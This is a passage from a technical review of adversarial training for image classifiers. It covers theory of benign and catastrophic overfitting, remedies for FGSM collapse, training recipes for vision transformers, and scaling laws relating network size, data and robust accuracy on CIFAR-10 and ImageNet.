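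The lower bound on the number of samples in the Gaussian model holds for learners of every size, so it isn't a reason to prefer a small network. But it helps explain why overfitting is so much worse in adversarial training. If robustness needs many more samples, a network may still be able to fit noise in a dataset that seems large enough for it.

### When overfitting does little harm

Overfitting is called benign when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen under adversarial attack in a simplified transformer with one self-attention layer and a fixed output layer. Each input is a set of patches, one containing a signal vector that identifies the class and the others containing only Gaussian noise. The labels are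 always correct.

Let μ be the signal vector and SNR the ratio of its length to the typical length of a noise patch. If *n* × SNR² is large enough and the budget is moderate, adversarial training brings the attacked training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

where *C* is a constant. With a small budget, the attention layer learns to focus on the signal patch. With a moderate one, the perturbations prevent this, and the attention stays spread evenly over all the patches. The transformer then behaves like a linear model, which can still succeed but needs a stronger signal or more data, and takes longer to train.

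Zhang, Ding and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% once the attack budget ε reaches the length of μ. However, the guarantee of low error can hold only when ε is below 0.71 times that length. The two classes' signals are perpendicular, so they are about 1.41 times the length of μ apart. An attacker with a budget of half that distance can move both to the same midpoint, where any classifier must get at least half of the cases wrong.

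In experiments on artificial data with 2 to 22 training samples, the boundary between success and failure followed *n* × SNR², as predicted. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise. However, the theorem requires *d* to be much larger than *n*². CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because each picture has 3,072 values and *n*² is 2.5 billion. The theorem also does not compare networks of different sizes.

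The correct labels may explain much of the difference from Hassani and Javanmard's result. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that overfitting can make adversarial risk grow without limit. According to Zhang, Ding and colleagues, the proof is about regression with substantial noise, where fitting the data makes the model steeper.

### What carries over to deep networks

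The basic mechanism probably applies to deep networks too. Their robust overfitting looks like the same effect, and early stopping and extra data reduce it, as the theory would suggest. The law of robustness also covers deep networks, but it only limits how smooth a closely fitted network can be. It is consistent with the √(*mH*) lemma of Wu and colleagues, which caps the slope of networks near their random starting weights.

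The theory's ratio *N*/*n* does not indicate the best size for real networks. Even WRN-40-1, a very thin network, has about 11 parameters per CIFAR-10 training picture, and WRN-34-10 has more than 900. Every WideResNet in the experiments is therefore far above *N*/*n* = 1. Rice and colleagues found that final robust error peaks at width 5, which is roughly 180 parameters per picture. Hassani and Javanmard analyse only fully trained networks, so their curves correspond to results at the end of training.

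Extra parameters have a different effect when a network learns its features. In the random features model, they add more random combinations of the input, and a small network can already represent the true rule. In a deep network, they can help find better features for a task that small networks cannot represent well. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* found that larger networks were more robust after ordinary training, the opposite of what the random features model would suggest, and checked that failed attacks did not explain the result.

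Hassani and Javanmard say their theory agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks are less stable. The agreement is loose, because raising λ restored most of the lost stability, and the random features model has nothing that corresponds to λ.

The effect of extra parameters on robustness can also depend on the type of attack. Hassani and Javanmard, and Bubeck and Sellke, limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while most image experiments limit the change to each input value. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows that a linear model can become more robust to one of these attacks and less robust to the other as its number of features grows. The attack increases the model's error by the perturbation limit times a norm of the weights. This norm is the Euclidean norm when the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited,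 and the sum of the absolute weights when the change to each value is limited.

In one example, *m* weak features each have a weight of 1/√*m*. The Euclidean norm of the weights is always 1, but their sum is √*m*. Going from 100 to 10,000 features cuts the clean squared error from 0.01 to 0.0001. With a limit of 0.01 on the change to each value, the amount an attack adds to the error rises from 0.1 to 1. The features shrink as their number grows, so the fixed limit becomes larger relative to them. Adding features to a linear model also gives the attacker more inputs to change, whereas widening an image classifier leaves the number of pixels the same.

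## Training on cheap one-step attacks

The theory so far assumes that the trainer finds the worst permitted perturbation. For large networks, researchers often use a one-step attack instead, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden and almost total loss of robustness. Some experiments suggest that this happens sooner in larger networks. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, found that some large transformers were less robust than smaller ones after one-step training. But the differences were under 3 points, so these networks had not overfit catastrophically.

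### The cost of each step

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch, including one of each for the weight update, while one-step training needs two of each. Wu, Gu and colleagues took 86 hours to train ViT-Base with one-step attacks on eight A100 GPUs. At the same speed per pass, ten-step training would take almost three weeks.

They used Fast AT, a method that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced in *Fast is better than free*. It adds a random start to FGSM:

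$$\delta=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget, Π is the same projection as in PGD, and the recommended step size α is 1.25ε.

### How robustness collapses

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget. To measure how close it is to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the loss gradient at a picture with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. The cosine similarity between the two, called gradient alignment, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their ResNet-18, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, collapsed as follows:

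1. For about 22 epochs, the loss was nearly linear and FGSM worked well. PGD never raised the average loss to more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss.
2. FGSM tests only one point around each picture. The network can lower its training loss by resisting every permitted change, but also by bending the loss so that it rises and then falls again before that point.
3. Around epoch 23, the network found the second solution. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient no longer showed where the harmful perturbations were.
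4. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The training attacks had become harmless, so training did nothing to repair the damage.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows the bend directly. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 did well against an FGSM step of 6/255 but badly against one of only 2/255. Unlike robust overfitting, the collapse also destroys PGD robustness on the training images.

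The network may use the perturbation as a clue to the label. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, computed FGSM perturbations for randomly chosen labels. A collapsed ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 then predicted the random label for more than 90% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance. At 8/255, the share was about 40%. This is an extreme form of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

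Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in more detail. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along the way, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so someone watching only the training loss would miss the collapse.

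### Do larger networks collapse sooner?

The most direct comparison comes from He and colleagues. With the same settings, ResNet-18 collapsed at epoch 23 and WRN-28-10, which has about three times as many parameters, at epoch 15. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, ResNet-18 collapsed at epoch 10 and WRN-28-10 at epoch 4. To make the collapse occur reliably, He and colleagues used no random start and no penalty on large weights.

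Each case has only one training curve. Pan's three ResNet-18 runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which suggests that an eight-epoch gap is not due to chance alone. But the two networks differ in more than size. For example, WRN-28-10 has only 16 channels in its first layer, while ResNet-18 has 64.

Larger networks also seem to need stronger protection against collapse. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented collapse by adding random noise of up to twice the budget before the FGSM step, without clipping the result. This setting worked for a PreActResNet-18 in every experiment but one, but a WRN-28-10 needed double the noise on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter attack step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

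Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) ignore the smallest gradient entries when they compute the attack in *ZeroGrad*. They had to ignore a larger share for WRN-34-10 than for PreActResNet-18. They suggest that wider networks are more vulnerable because they have more filters. With the stronger setting, however, the wide network was more robust than the smaller one.

Small networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this happen in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had started to amplify fine noise, and setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

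Whether training collapses also depends on chance and small details of the training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training collapsed in one of three runs with the same recipe. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a random start collapsed and plain FGSM did not, while de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite. None of these comparisons has several runs at each width or depth within one model family, which a convincing test of size would need.

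### Nineteen transformers on ImageNet

Wu, Gu and colleagues trained nineteen transformers from five families with Fast AT at 2/255 and tested them with 100-step PGD. They write that larger models were less robust than smaller ones within the ViT, CaiT and LeViT families. The table gives their detailed results for nine of these networks, including separate versions trained and tested at 4/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, 2/255 version | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
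|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.1 | 69.09% | 48.28% | 31.20% |
| ViT-Small | 22 | 71.37% | 49.41% | 33.82% |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 70.31% | 50.06% | 33.39% |
| CaiT-XXS24 | 12.0 | 72.84% | 54.26% | 32.09% |
| CaiT-XXS36 | 17.3 | 74.01% | 55.41% | 34.28% |
| CaiT-S36 | 68.2 | 72.51% | 52.76% | 32.84% |
| LeViT-128 | 7.8 | 67.30% | 44.87% | 32.09% |
| LeViT-256 | 11.0 | 68.69% | 46.89% | 33.62% |
| LeViT-384 | 39.0 | 70.01% | 46.13% | 31.04% |

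The figures support only part of the claim. In the ViT family, robustness at 2/255 rises with size, although another table in the same paper lists ViT-Base at 49.26%, slightly below ViT-Small. In the other two families, the middle network is the most robust. The clearest drop is from CaiT-XXS36 to CaiT-S36, which is wider but has the same number of blocks. CaiT-S36 is also 1.5 points less robust at 2/255 than CaiT-XXS24, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

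None of these networks had collapsed when tested. CaiT-S36 kept 52.5% accuracy under one of the stronger attacks from AutoAttack, while a collapsed network's accuracy would be close to zero. Its robustness declined gradually during training, which looks more like robust overfitting than collapse. Its clean accuracy was also lower than CaiT-XXS36's, whereas clean accuracy rose in the collapse that Pan tracked.

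Catastrophic overfitting may still have played some part. When Wu, Gu and colleagues repeated Fast AT three times, training was very unstable and accuracy occasionally dropped to zero. A network that collapses and recovers could lose useful training time. Swin-Base, another large transformer, trained steadily. It restricts attention to small windows of the image, which Wu, Gu and colleagues think reduces overfitting.

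### Why dropping patches helps

Wu, Gu and colleagues found that training became more stable when they removed random image patches or applied dropout (randomly setting values to zero) after the self-attention layers. They suggest that both act as regularization, making it harder for the network to fit the training attacks too closely. Results from He and colleagues suggest a more specific reason. If a network recognizes the perturbation itself, doing so may be harder when a different part of the pattern is missing each time.

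Random dropping stabilized training but lowered robust accuracy. When it saved about 40% of the computation, the robust accuracy of ViT-Base at 2/255 fell from 50.1% to 36.8%, and that of CaiT-XXS24 fell from 54.3% to 39.5%. CaiT-S36 lost less than 2 points. With dropping, larger networks were more robust than smaller ones in all three families, mainly because the smaller ones had lost more.

Attention-Guided Adversarial Training, the paper's own method, avoids most of this loss by dropping the patches that have the least influence on the others. It cut ViT-Base's training time from 86 to 56 hours and raised its robust accuracy to 51.1%. LeViT-384 also no longer fell behind LeViT-256, scoring 48.6% against 47.1%. CaiT-S36, at 53.5%, was still less robust than both smaller CaiTs. Unstable training may therefore explain the LeViT result, but it is less likely to explain all of the CaiT result.

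### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test the network regularly with PGD and stop training before robustness collapses, as Wong and colleagues did. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead restored robustness by switching to PGD training for a few batches when the collapse began.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs and measured with 50-step PGD.

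| Training | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Fast AT | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, and it can be hard to tune for larger networks. de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive GradAlign setting for WRN-28-10 on SVHN at perturbation budgets of 6/255 and above.

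Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let *g* be the gradient before the step, *p* its sign and *g′* the gradient after the step. The ratio

$$v=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step with the slope before it. If *v* is close to 1, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is safe. If the slope has fallen, a long step may overshoot the peak. The next step size is therefore

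$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

or simply 2ε if *v* is 1 or more. The method uses a running average of *v* and draws a random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value. It costs almost nothing because the weight update already computes most of what *g′* requires. Teymourian and colleagues report that one fixed setting prevented collapse in ResNets, a WideResNet, a vision transformer and a fourth design. This makes it the most promising of these remedies for large networks, although the paper's detailed comparisons mostly use PreActResNet-18.

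Pan resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With a stronger one-step training loss, this method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with weight averaging. Without the resets, half the runs collapsed. Pan tested only ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, and notes that four runs without a collapse are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

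### Which drops this could explain

Catastrophic overfitting cannot explain the drops in robustness that Wu, Chen and colleagues found in wide networks or that Huang and colleagues found in networks with large last stages. Both groups trained on multi-step attacks, and their networks stayed robust to PGD. Multi-step training can collapse too, but He and colleagues saw this at a perturbation limit of 16/255 with few or very large steps.

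A collapse of the larger networks could explain Shen's result if Shen trained on FGSM examples. Collapse might also contribute to the smaller drops in Awad and colleagues' transformers, because models can collapse under "free" adversarial training when the perturbation budget is large. However, their ViT-Large kept far too much robustness to have collapsed.

A collapse can cause a moderate drop even when researchers keep the best checkpoint. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 reached 36.4% with FGSM and early stopping, but 45.4% when they shortened the training step from 8/255 to 7/255. A larger network that collapses earlier has less time to become robust before its best checkpoint. Fast AT's standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 5.3 points, compared with 0.1 for PGD training, according to Pan's list of results from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which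 compares over twenty fast methods on the same networks.

Researchers could test this explanation on the transformers by retraining each of the three CaiTs several times with multi-step attacks, keeping the budget and all other settings the same. Three-step PGD would need twice as many passes as Fast AT, or about 150 hours per run for CaiT-S36. If CaiT-S36 then overtook the smaller networks, the one-step attack would be the likely cause of its deficit. If it stayed behind, the cause would be something else, perhaps a training recipe that suits large transformers poorly. Measuring gradient alignment every few hundred batches in the Fast AT runs would also show whether brief collapses occurred between checkpoints.

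## Whether larger networks are trained enough, and well enough

Shen suggests that larger models are less robust partly because they train less efficiently. Researchers may be training them with settings that suit other networks, or giving them too few images and too little computation. Good evidence supports both explanations. Poor settings have lowered the robust accuracy of vision transformers by more than 10 points, far more than the usual gap between a large network and a small one. Too little data or computation has a smaller effect. It can explain why a smaller network is more robust when both networks get the same amount of computation, but not when both train on the same images for the same number of epochs.

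### Settings borrowed from ordinary training

Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and ordinary training usually makes up for this with heavy data augmentation. The standard recipe combines CutMix with MixUp (blending two pictures), RandAugment (applying random distortions) and Random Erasing (blanking out part of a picture).

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) shows that the standard recipe works badly in adversarial training. Its main network, XCiT-S12, is a transformer with 26 million parameters. After ordinary training, XCiT-S12 reached 82% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. After adversarial training with the standard recipe, it reached 28.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while a ResNet-50 from another study reached 35.5%.

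They then made three changes, one after another:

1. They raised ε gradually over the first ten epochs, which added 0.7 points of robust accuracy.
2. They dropped the heavy augmentation and kept only cropping, flipping and small colour changes, which added 9.4 points.
3. They increased weight decay tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, which added 3.0 points.

Robust accuracy rose 13.1 points to 41.8%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. Each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were made. For example, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal suspect that stronger weight decay helps because the heavy augmentation was removed.

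The same changes helped three other designs of similar size, as the table shows.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy, standard recipe | Robust accuracy, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 0.08% (training failed) | 44.44% |

The new recipe completely reverses the order of the four networks. With the standard recipe alone, PoolFormer would have seemed the most robust design and ConvNeXt useless. PoolFormer's light recipe kept the old weight decay because training collapsed with the higher value, so even these settings don't suit every network.

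In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered the clean accuracy of all four designs by 1 to 2 points, so the standard settings suit their original purpose. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal suggest that adversarial training already makes the task so hard that heavily distorted pictures use up the network's capacity without helping it generalize. They also found that attacks with few steps stayed more effective throughout training under the light recipe, so the network kept learning from stronger attacks.

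They also used the recipe to train larger versions of XCiT. With one-step training attacks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.8% for XCiT-S12 to 45.2% for XCiT-M12 (46 million parameters), but fell to 43.8% for XCiT-L12 (104 million). This drop did not appear under ten-step PGD, where XCiT-L12 scored 52.2% and XCiT-M12 scored 51.5%. When they trained XCiT-L12 on two-step attacks instead, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.6%, the highest of the three models.

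This is some of the most direct evidence that a larger network can fall behind because of its training. However, the 2.4-point lead compares XCiT-L12 after two-step training with XCiT-M12 after one-step training. XCiT-M12 might also have gained from a second step, so the larger network's true lead could be smaller.

### Starting weights, gradient clipping and optimizers

Transformers can fail even more badly on small datasets. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Mo, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-Base, which has about 86 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Trained from random weights, the model classified only about 30% of the attacked training pictures correctly. It probably didn't lack capacity, since Singla and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached more than 80% with about an eighth of the parameters.

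Starting with weights from ordinary training on ImageNet raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points. Pretraining on a larger, 14-million-image version of ImageNet did no better.

Gradient clipping mattered even more. At the start of training, ViT-Base's gradients became so large that the weight updates ruined the network, leaving it at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Mo and colleagues solved this by shrinking any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1, and ViT-Base then reached 48.3%. A smaller transformer, DeiT-S, also rose from 10% to 47.3%, while Swin-B gained only 0.4 points. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks, so someone who copied a convolutional training recipe could easily leave it out.

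These studies give conflicting advice on several points. Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp improved robustness on CIFAR-10, but Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal got better results on ImageNet without them. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 is much smaller, so a pretrained transformer overfits it more easily. Both groups found that RandAugment made results worse.

Mo and colleagues also got better results with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer for convolutional networks, than with AdamW, the usual one for transformers. The best robust accuracy they got with ViT-Base was 49.1% using SGD and 46.8% using AdamW. AdamW failed completely on Swin-B with one of the two learning-rate schedules.

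In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-Base that reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with SGD, compared with 94.4% with Lion, an optimizer that gives every weight an update of about the same size. They took the SGD learning rate from a WideResNet recipe, which may be why SGD did so badly. Switching from SGD to Lion raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points.

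### A transformer with a third of the parameters

With suitable settings and enough data, transformers can outperform WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Wu, Song and colleagues used 2×2-pixel patches and added 50 million pictures generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images. They trained with TRADES on 10-step attacks.

After 2,000 epochs, ViT-Base had 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier WRN-70-16 had reached 70.7% with the same number of generated images and epochs. ViT-Base has 85 million parameters, compared with 267 million for WRN-70-16, and needs a little over half as much computation per image.

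The lead of 0.6 points is small, and part of it comes from tuning. Wu, Song and colleagues tried five values of λ and got the best result with 3, whereas 5 works best for WideResNets. With λ = 5, the transformer scored 71.0%, only 0.3 points ahead, but it still did at least as well as a network three times its size. Their larger transformer, ViT-Large, reached 72.2% under the same schedule, so the smaller transformer's success against WRN-70-16 is better evidence about the two designs than about size.

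The transformer's robustness depended heavily on the generated pictures. In shorter runs of 1,000 epochs, ViT-Base had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, and 73.8% when generated pictures made up 90% of the training data. For comparison, Rice and colleagues found that 500,000 extra pictures raised ResNet-18's best robust accuracy by 6.5 points. An experiment that trains only on CIFAR-10 could therefore make a large transformer look much less robust than it would be with more data.

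### Small networks get stuck too

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that small networks can have even more trouble with training than large ones. Because training problems are not limited to large networks, they are a weaker explanation for a general advantage of small ones.

They studied how the training loss changes as the weights change. In ordinary training, a small change in the weights of a smooth network changes the gradient only slightly. In adversarial training, it can also make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, they prove that

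$$\|g(\theta_1)-g(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;c\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2k\epsilon$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss under the worst attack, *c* limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and *k* limits how fast it changes with the image. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights get closer, but the second does not. A larger attack budget allows larger jumps in the gradient, which makes it harder for gradient descent to converge.

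This is an upper bound, so it allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen. Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 supported it. With larger budgets, the network took longer to move away from its starting weights, and its gradients were still large at the end of training.

Adversarial training also tends to produce "dead" ReLU units, which output zero for every picture, because such units are perfectly stable under attack. If every unit in a layer dies, which is more likely in narrow networks because their layers have few units, the network gives the same answer to every picture, and no gradient can pass through the layer to repair it.

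On MNIST, with a very large perturbation budget (ε) of 0.4 of the brightness range, the narrowest convolutional networks failed to learn when ε was constant. These networks had 4 or 8 filters in the first layer and twice as many in the second. They trained successfully when Liu, Salzmann and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero.

Mądry and colleagues saw tiny MNIST networks give every image the same label, and concluded that the networks were too small to represent a robust boundary. The later result suggests that some of these networks may have had enough capacity but got stuck early in training. This is uncertain because the two studies used different networks and budgets.

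Gradually raising ε also helped larger networks, but only modestly. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.7% to 44.3% under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal gained 4.4 points from it with a small transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, but only 0.7 with XCiT-S12 on the full dataset. None of these results suggests that large networks benefit more than small ones.

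### Adding capacity during training

Ye and colleagues' method, GRAPE, gradually enlarges the network instead of the budget. The inner layers of each ResNet-18 block start at a quarter of their normal width, and each expansion widens one block by about 15%. New channels don't affect the output at first, so an expansion doesn't disturb what the network has already learned.

Two control experiments show how much of the gain comes from growth and how much from smoothing the loss with respect to the weights.

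| Training of ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.70% |
| Growth only | 53.28% |
| Smoothing only | 56.05% |
| Smoothing, growing to the standard shape | 56.52% |
| Smoothing, growing where the method chooses | 56.94% |

Smoothing alone accounts for most of the improvement. Growing the network adds 1.6 points without smoothing, but only 0.5 to 0.9 points with it. Ye and colleagues match the computation the finished network uses to classify a picture, not the computation used to train it.

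A network may therefore do slightly better if its capacity increases gradually. But Ye and colleagues tested only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without AutoAttack, so their results don't show whether a larger network would benefit more from this gradual increase than a smaller one.

### A formula for size and data

Even with good settings, a large network may not see enough images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the number of parameters and training images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. Each network saw almost every picture only once. They then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test pictures:

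$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss due to limited network size, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is the loss due to limited data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many pictures. All of these refer to the TRADES loss with λ = 5, which combines errors on clean pictures with instability under attack.

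The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. *B* and *E* depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. For perfect images, *B* = 9.89 and *E* = 0.48, while for images from the best generator in the study, the formula gives *B* ≈ 7.53 and *E* ≈ 0.561.

The computation needed for training is about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations. The corresponding factor for language models is only 6. Two things explain the difference:

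- A training step with a 10-step attack and TRADES costs as much as about 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary step.
- A convolution uses each weight at many positions in the picture. In WRN-34-10, the average is about 146 positions per weight.

Each use takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which gives 27 × 2 × 146, or about 7,900. The factor would be higher for Huang and colleagues' networks with small last stages, because their weights are concentrated in the early stages, where each weight is used more often.

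### The best size for a fixed amount of computation

A fixed amount of computation fixes the product *K* = *ND*. Doubling the number of parameters then means halving the number of pictures. Substituting *D* = *K*/*N* gives a loss that depends only on *N*:

$$L(N)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,N^{\beta}}{K^{\beta}}+E$$

The first term falls as *N* grows and the second rises, so there is a best size in between. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by *N* gives

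$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, a 1% larger network lowers the loss by as much as 1% fewer pictures would raise it. Solving for *N* gives the best size:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}K^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the fitted values, the best network size grows as computation *K* to the power of about 0.49, and the best number of images grows as *K* to the power of 0.51. Ten times as much computation should therefore go into a network about 3.1 times as large and a dataset about 3.2 times as large.

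The earlier WRN-70-16, for example, has 267 million parameters and trained for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images in total. The table shows what the formula predicts for networks of other sizes trained with the same amount of computation. The last column uses the study's conversion from loss to accuracy under PGD.

| Parameters (millions) | Pictures (millions) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including *E* | Predicted robust accuracy |
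|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,335 | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.739 | 70.3% |
| 79 | 338 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 93 (best) | 287 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 267 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.046 | 0.147 | 0.755 | 69.2% |

Beyond the best size, adding parameters lowers the loss by less than the accompanying reduction in training pictures raises it. Doubling the size of the 267-million-parameter network would reduce the loss from limited size by about 0.010, but halving its training pictures would add about 0.019.

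The table also shows that the penalty for exceeding the best size is mild. A network almost three times the best size loses about 0.4 points of accuracy, and one more than ten times the best size loses about 2. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size would need only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, which makes a smaller network attractive if it will be run many times.

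These predictions are less reliable at the extremes. The runs used to fit the formula had at most 100 million images, and the smallest networks did worse than the formula predicts when they trained on many good images. So the true accuracy of the 20-million-parameter network would probably be lower than 70.3%.

The best network size also depends on the quality of the training pictures. In a separate analysis, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the best size directly from the training curves. It grew as computation to the power 0.73 with pictures from their worst generator, compared with 0.56 with pictures from a good one. Training on more poor pictures improves the network little, so more of the computation should go into size.

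### Testing the prediction

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same amount of computation as the larger WRN-70-16. WRN-82-8 reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than WRN-70-16. They trained networks of intermediate size with the same amount of computation, and robust accuracy fell as size increased.

Size explains only part of the 0.9-point gap. The older network trained repeatedly on the same 50 million generated images, while the newer one trained on more varied images from better generators. With equally good images, the formula predicts a gap of only about 0.4 points.

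The table lists the most relevant CIFAR-10 results. The picture counts include repeats. They are calculated from the number of epochs, except for WRN-82-8, whose count is calculated from the amount of computation.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pictures seen (millions) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 70.69% |
| ViT-Base | 85 | 100 | 71.31% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | about 340 | 71.59% |
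| ViT-Large | 302 | 100 | 72.17% |
| ViT-Base | 85 | 300 | 72.52% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 500 | 73.71% |
| ViT-Large | 302 | 500 | 74.97% |

The transformers show the same pattern as the WideResNets. Each training step takes about 3.3 times as long for ViT-Large as for ViT-Base, so ViT-Base could be trained on 300 million images in slightly less time than ViT-Large needed for 100 million. With these roughly equal training times, ViT-Base scored 72.5% and ViT-Large 72.2%, which is practically a tie because the difference is only 35 of the 10,000 test images. When both were trained on the same number of images, ViT-Large led by 0.9 points, and it gained another 2.8 points when trained on five times as many.

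Wu, Chen and colleagues trained their width-5 and width-10 networks on the same pictures for the same number of epochs, so the wider networks got equal data but more computation. With *D* fixed, a larger *N* always lowers the loss in the formula, so the formula predicts that width 10 should do better. It cannot explain the reversal they found, in which width 5 did slightly better at the usual λ.

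The formula also leaves out robust overfitting, because it is based on networks that saw almost every picture only once. Most studies train networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 100 or more passes, and early stopping can then change which network looks better. Too little data may still hurt a large network in those studies by leading it to memorize the pictures, an effect the formula does not describe.

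### How much more scale can achieve

The most robust networks are all large. A network based on WRN-94-16 leads Bunzel's 2026 survey with 75.3% robust accuracy, and Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-Large is just behind at 75.0%. Training networks this large well takes a lot of computation. WRN-94-16 took about seven times as much as WRN-70-16 and gained 3.0 points.

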